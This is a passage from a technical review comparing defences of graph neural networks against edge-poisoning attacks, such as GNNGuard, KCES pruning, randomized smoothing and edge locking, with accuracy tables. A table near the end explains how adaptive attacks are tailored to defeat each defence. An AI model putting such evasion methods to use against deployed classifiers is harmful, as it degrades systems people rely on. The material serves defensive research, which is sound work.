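Adversarial training follows the same idea but uses an approximate attack instead of an exact worst case. Before each update, FLAG, the example in the 2023 tests, shifts node features slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then trains on the result. It never alters edges, so there is little reason to expect it to stop structural attacks.

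Training on simulated attacks (adversarial training) needs a clean graph to start from, as locks do. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* that if an attacker has already altered the training graph, adversarial training teaches the model to keep its predictions stable around the altered version, which may reinforce the attack.

### Giving suspicious edges less weight

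GNNGuard relies on homophily. Before each round of averaging, it compares the current states of the two nodes on every edge, removes edges with a cosine similarity below 0.1, and gives more weight to the remaining neighbours that are more similar.

Suppose a node has three neighbours with similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05. GNNGuard removes the third neighbour and scales the other two similarities to sum to one, which gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33. It gives the node itself a weight of 0.33. The published code then applies an exponential function to these weights, producing 1.95, 1.40 and 1.40, before smoothing them across rounds and normalising them. One remaining neighbour is twice as similar as the other but gets only 1.4 times the weight, so most of the protection in this example comes from the cut-off that removes the third neighbour.

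RobustGNN, the other modified model in the tests, represents each node's hidden state as a probability distribution. It gives less weight to features with high variance, on the theory that attacks make a node's state more uncertain.

### Voting over altered copies

Randomized smoothing, which Wang and colleagues applied to graphs, takes a vote among the model's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the graph. Its guarantee comes from comparing how likely each copy is before and after an attack.

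Suppose each node pair keeps its original state in a copy with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. One class wins 98 per cent of the votes, and the attacker then changes a single pair. Copies with that pair in its original state fall from 90 per cent of the total to 10 per cent. In the worst case, the class had won all of those copies, so its 90 points from them fall to 10. Its other 8 points came from copies with the pair switched, which are now nine times as likely, so they grow to 72. The class still has at least 82 per cent of the vote, so the prediction cannot change.

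If the class had won 94 per cent of the vote, the same calculation would leave 46 per cent, too little to guarantee a majority. With a switching probability of 0.3, the class would need only about 79 per cent to withstand one change, but the copies would be much less like the real graph, so the model would probably classify them less accurately.

In practice the defender estimates the vote from a sample of copies, so the guarantee is statistical and each prediction requires many runs of the model.

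### Pruning after an attack

Pruning changes the data, as locking does, but it starts from a graph that the attacker may already have altered. GNN-Jaccard, an early method, deletes edges between nodes that have few features in common. A more recent method, KCES, comes from Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*. It scores every edge by its influence on a measure of complexity:

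1. Average each node's features with those of its neighbours.
2. Group the nodes into clusters and use the clusters as provisional labels, y.
3. Build a matrix S that records how similar the averaged features of each pair of nodes are, and calculate the complexity 2·yᵀS⁻¹y / N, where N is the number of nodes.
4. Remove each edge in turn, recalculate the complexity, and record the size of the change.
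5. Delete the edges with the largest changes.

The complexity is high when similar nodes have different labels. For example, with two nodes, S has 0.5 on its diagonal. If their similarity value is 0.4, the complexity is 2.2 if both labels are 1 and 20 if one is 1 and the other is −1. A hostile edge between two clusters makes their members more similar after averaging, so it tends to have a large influence.

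Accuracy after metattack had changed up to 25 per cent of the edges before training:

| Accuracy in per cent | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no attack | 83.7 | 72.5 | 85.7 | 56.2 |
| GCN, metattack | 53.1 | 57.6 | 46.1 | 36.9 |
| GNNGuard, metattack | 70.8 | 64.8 | 83.4 | 75.1 |
| GNN-Jaccard, metattack | 75.3 | 70.1 | 84.2 | 74.9 |
| KCES, metattack | 83.0 | 71.9 | 86.5 | 76.6 |

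KCES brings an ordinary GCN almost back to its original accuracy on the first three networks. The Flickr figures are weaker evidence of robustness, because KCES also raised accuracy there from 56.2 to 76.3 per cent without an attack. Many of Flickr's own edges evidently mislead a GCN, so removing edges can improve accuracy whether or not anyone has attacked the graph.

Jia and colleagues motivate the method with a mathematical bound on the model's test error after an edge is removed. The bound does not explain why pruning should help, because it is higher for edges with large scores. The score also does not show whether removing the edge raises or lowers the complexity. The case for deleting high-scoring edges is therefore experimental. On attacked versions of Cora and Pubmed, deleting them gave better accuracy than deleting edges at random, and deleting low-scoring edges gave the worst results.

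The defender chooses what share of edges to delete by testing values from 10 to 90 per cent on validation nodes. Deleting edges on this scale is a much larger intervention than locking a few hundred, but nobody has to enforce it, because the defender prunes only the classifier's copy of the graph.

### Two model-side designs from 2025

*Grimm*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, attaches a monitor to an existing GNN while it trains. The monitor records how each node's hidden features change from one round of training to the next. It generates many possible patterns of change, discards those that resemble patterns it treats as reliable, and uses the rest to detect anomalies. If a node and one of its edges both look abnormal, Grimm deletes the edge. If only the node does, Grimm treats an edge as missing and tries replacements until the pattern looks normal. It then restores the model's earlier weights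 to undo some of the damage.

The paper proves that some function can use these patterns to separate attacked nodes from others. The proof doesn't guarantee that Grimm's detectors will find that function, so the evidence that Grimm protects a model still has to come from experiments.

*Graph Agent Network*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, addresses attackers who use a defended model to plan a second attack. It cites earlier experiments in which such attacks misled 72.8 per cent of nodes despite a leading defence. The design gives every node its own small model, which exchanges information only with direct neighbours, so that malicious information spreads less easily. To help find hostile edges, a small model estimates another node's degree from that node's features and, if the estimate is wrong, checks how plausible the node's edges are. The paper reports that its design had the highest accuracy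 on altered graphs among the defences compared.

### Accuracy under the same attacks

Tao and colleagues compared locks with model-side defences in two papers, both of which allowed metattack to change up to 20 per cent of the edges. The other attack, which they call the surrogate attack, uses the worst-case graphs from the certificate. Each cell below gives the accuracy in per cent without an attack, under the surrogate attack, and under metattack.

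In 2021, Tao and colleagues locked 5 per cent of the edges:

| 2021 | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.5 / 74.3 / 72.9 | 83.7 / 79.8 / 77.5 | 90.5 / 84.8 / 79.2 |
| Robust training, RCE | 73.6 / 74.3 / 72.7 | 82.0 / 77.8 / 73.4 | 86.7 / 84.7 / 79.7 |
| Robust training, CEM | 71.9 / 71.1 / 67.8 | 80.9 / 77.7 / 71.6 | 86.3 / 82.9 / 77.5 |
| Locked edges | 74.5 / 74.6 / 74.3 | 83.7 / 83.5 / 81.5 | 90.5 / 85.6 / 84.0 |

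In 2023, Tao and colleagues locked 5 per cent of node pairs or 5 per cent of nodes, and built their versions of GNNGuard and RobustGNN on π-PPNP for a fair comparison:

| 2023 | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.6 / 66.6 / 64.2 | 84.8 / 74.4 / 70.3 | 90.1 / 63.1 / 67.2 |
| Robust training, RCE | 72.5 / 70.5 / 59.6 | 77.5 / 46.2 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 69.9 / 59.5 |
| Robust training, CEM | 71.0 / 67.7 / 58.6 | 80.2 / 51.6 / 66.4 | 87.8 / 71.1 / 59.3 |
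| FLAG | 70.5 / 54.0 / 59.4 | 85.3 / 69.4 / 71.7 | 88.2 / 40.5 / 41.3 |
| RobustGNN | 70.3 / 58.6 / 57.8 | 77.1 / 60.2 / 66.5 | 86.1 / 76.8 / 73.7 |
| GNNGuard | 73.1 / 64.1 / 71.9 | 84.1 / 77.7 / 76.7 | 87.2 / 66.9 / 78.0 |
| Locked pairs | 74.6 / 74.6 / 61.4 | 84.8 / 82.5 / 70.4 | 90.1 / 89.8 / 70.8 |
| Locked nodes | 74.6 / 71.2 / 72.5 | 84.8 / 76.3 / 76.1 | 90.1 / 80.0 / 82.1 |

In the 2023 tests with metattack, accuracy with locked nodes was within a point of accuracy with GNNGuard on the two citation networks. On Reddit, it was four points higher with locked nodes. The papers don't report how much the results vary between runs, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. GNNGuard lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 to 2.9 points, but it didn't require the defender to lock any nodes.

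Robust training did worse than no defence under metattack on all three networks in 2023. It prepares the model for an attacker with a separate limit on changes at each node, and metattack has no such limits. Robust training's result under the surrogate attack on Cora-ML is harder to explain, because this is the kind of attack it prepares for. Accuracy was 46.2 per cent with RCE and 74.4 per cent with no defence. In 2021 the figures were 77.8 per cent with RCE and 79.8 per cent with no defence.

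### Why about 400 locks helped more than 395,000

On Cora-ML, locking about 400 edges raised accuracy under metattack by 4.0 points in 2021, while locking about 395,000 pairs raised it by only 0.1 points in 2023. On Citeseer, locking pairs reduced accuracy.

A lock can cause such a loss without lowering the worst case if it blocks a change that would have helped by accident. In the earlier averaging example, a node's scores add up to 2, and each hostile edge subtracts 1. Suppose an attacker with three changes aims at other nodes and happens to give this one two hostile neighbours and one friendly neighbour. The total is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1, so the prediction stays the same. If the defender had locked the pair with the friendly neighbour, the total would be 0, and the prediction would no longer be secure. With or without that lock, three changes could lower the total to −1 at worst.

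The two tests also differed in where the locks went. In the setting that the 2021 budget comes from, the simulated attacker could remove edges at any node, so the algorithm could place locks anywhere. In the 2023 test, every lock started at a node with at least seven edges. Metattack could still connect two papers with two citations each, a pair that the algorithm would not lock.

Metattack seems to have been much stronger in 2023. The undefended model lost 14.5 points on Cora-ML, compared with 6.2 in 2021, although the stated budget was the same. The 2021 paper doesn't say whether metattack could add edges. If it mostly added them, as it did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, then locking existing edges could have prevented only its few deletions, and a gain of four points would be surprising. The 2021 attack may therefore have been limited to removing edges. In that case, the 2021 results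 show how well locks work against an attacker who cannot add edges, and they shouldn't be compared with the 2023 results for GNNGuard.

### What happens when the attacker knows the defence

The version of Metattack used in these tests was not designed to get around GNNGuard, FLAG or RobustGNN. Mujkanovic and colleagues studied how much such tests overstate robustness. They classified 49 published defences and, before running any experiments, chose seven that covered the main types. They then designed an adaptive attack for each of the seven.

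| Defence | How it works | How the attack adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with few shared features | Uses only edges that the filter would keep |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the graph with a simplified, low-rank version | Prefers edges that survive the simplification |
| ProGNN | Learns a cleaner graph during training | Leaves out a costly training term, uses several trained models, and starts from an attack on a GCN |
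| GRAND | Trains on copies with randomly deleted features | Fixes the randomness and starts from an attack on ProGNN |
| GNNGuard | Removes or down-weights edges between dissimilar nodes | Calculates gradients for edges below the cut-off too |
| RGCN | Uses distributions as hidden states | Follows the gradient directly, with a small numerical correction |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average with something close to a median | Calculates gradients for all possible neighbours |

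The attacker knew the model, its weights, the data and the defence. To make the test fair, Mujkanovic and colleagues first tuned the defences to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy. They then compared each adaptive attack with the usual test, in which researchers design an attack against an ordinary GCN and evaluate the defended model on the same altered graph.

For attacks on the whole network, robustness was measured by plotting accuracy against the share of edges changed and taking the area between this curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores the graph. A defender whose accuracy falls below that level would do better to discard the edges. For attacks on single nodes, the measure was the whole area under the curve. Adaptive attacks reduced these areas by 40 per cent on average. The areas cover a range of attack sizes, so this doesn't mean that accuracy fell by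 40 points.

Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24 per cent after changes to only 2 per cent of the edges, about 100 of them. GRAND and a defence based on robust averaging kept some of their advantage in certain settings, though less than their inventors had reported. A first working attack took about half an hour to develop for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

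The study covers FLAG and robust training only indirectly. Mujkanovic and colleagues left out adversarial training partly because adaptive poisoning attacks on it would require too much computation, and certificate-based training because its purpose is provable robustness. They listed the 2021 immunization paper among the 49 defences but did not attack its method.

The accuracy figures for locks probably have the same weakness, but the 2023 certificate still holds against an adaptive attacker. GNNGuard has no such guarantee, so a stronger attack could lower its accuracy further.

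Later work has followed the recommendation unevenly. Zhang and colleagues partly adapted their 2024 test to their own defence by choosing hostile edges that their language model was likely to rate as relevant. *Graph Agent Network* starts from attacks on the defended model. None of the attacks in the main comparisons by Jia and colleagues takes KCES into account, although an attacker could calculate the scores and choose edges that fall below the likely cut-off. Mujkanovic and colleagues published a collection of altered graphs that offers a quick first test for any new defence, but they stress that passing it doesn't replace testing against an attack designed for that defence.

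### Where each defence has the advantage

The strongest argument for model-side defences is that a platform can train a different model even if it cannot refuse connections. Locked pairs also do nothing against new accounts, whereas GNNGuard applies its rule to any edge that appears, including edges from those accounts.

| Defence | What the defender must control | Clean accuracy | Guarantee | New nodes | Size of tested graphs | Updating |
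|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked pairs | Changes to the chosen pairs | Unchanged | Exact for π-PPNP | Not covered | 3,000 nodes | New simulated attacks |
| Locked nodes | Every connection of the chosen nodes | Unchanged | Exact for π-PPNP, existing nodes only | Blocked at locked nodes, but not certified | 3,000 nodes | New simulated attacks |
| Protective edges | The classifier's copy of the graph | Can rise or fall | None without locks | Not covered | 20,000 nodes | Choose edges again |
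| Guardian nodes | The ability to add accounts | Not reported | None | Tested, not certified | 1.6 million nodes | Redesign guardians and retrain |
| Robust training | Training | Falls by 1–7 points | Exact for π-PPNP, existing nodes only | Tested, not certified | 3,000 nodes | Retrain |
| FLAG | Training | From −4 to +0.5 points | None | Tested, not certified | 3,000 nodes | Retrain |
| GNNGuard | The model | Falls by 1–3 points | None | Applies the same rule | 170,000 nodes | None until the model is retrained |
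| Randomized smoothing | The model's inputs | Tends to fall with more noise | Statistical, for any GNN | Needs a separate certificate | 2,700 nodes | Repeat the vote |
| KCES | The classifier's copy of the graph | Slightly higher on most graphs | None | Can remove their edges | 170,000 nodes | Score the edges again |

The sizes come from experiments and aren't fixed limits, but they reflect a difference in how much computation the methods need. The certificate behind the locks requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of nodes. KCES ran on a citation network with more than a million edges and kept a GCN at 58.6 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 69.3 per cent for the same method when there was no attack. On Pubmed, preparing the graph and training for 200 rounds took 6.4 seconds with KCES, 2.3 seconds for an undefended GCN, 415 seconds with GNNGuard and about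 two hours with ProGNN.

Ease of updating matters most on a network that changes every day. GNNGuard recalculates its weights whenever it makes a prediction, so new connections need no special treatment. Immunized node pairs stay protected as the graph grows, but the robustness certificate computed for the old graph no longer applies, and the best pairs to protect may change.

### Which combinations have been tested?

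Jia and colleagues used KCES to prune Cora before training several other models, including GNNGuard, ProGNN and RGCN. Pruning improved or maintained the models' accuracy with and without attacks, and the gains were clearest under strong attacks. ADGNN's guardians also improved existing cleaning methods. RoboGNN combines locks, added edges and robust training in one procedure.

Tao and colleagues tested locks and model-side defences separately, but in principle locks should combine well with robust training. For any fixed set of weights, locks never lower a worst-case margin, so a defender can add them to a robustly trained model without losing any certificates. The model would still have the lower clean accuracy that robust training causes.

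Locks could also complement GNNGuard. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that deleting edges was disproportionately effective against it, probably because its filter screens existing edges but cannot restore missing ones. If the defender kept a permanent record of genuine edges, deleting them would no longer work, and the attacker would have to add edges between nodes similar enough to pass the filter. The defender wouldn't need to lock hundreds of thousands of unconnected pairs.

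Like cleaning by similarity, KCES may conflict with locks, because it deletes influential edges and AdvImmune might lock some of the same ones. A defender who wanted to use both would have to prune first, and locking could not bring back any genuine edges that pruning had removed.
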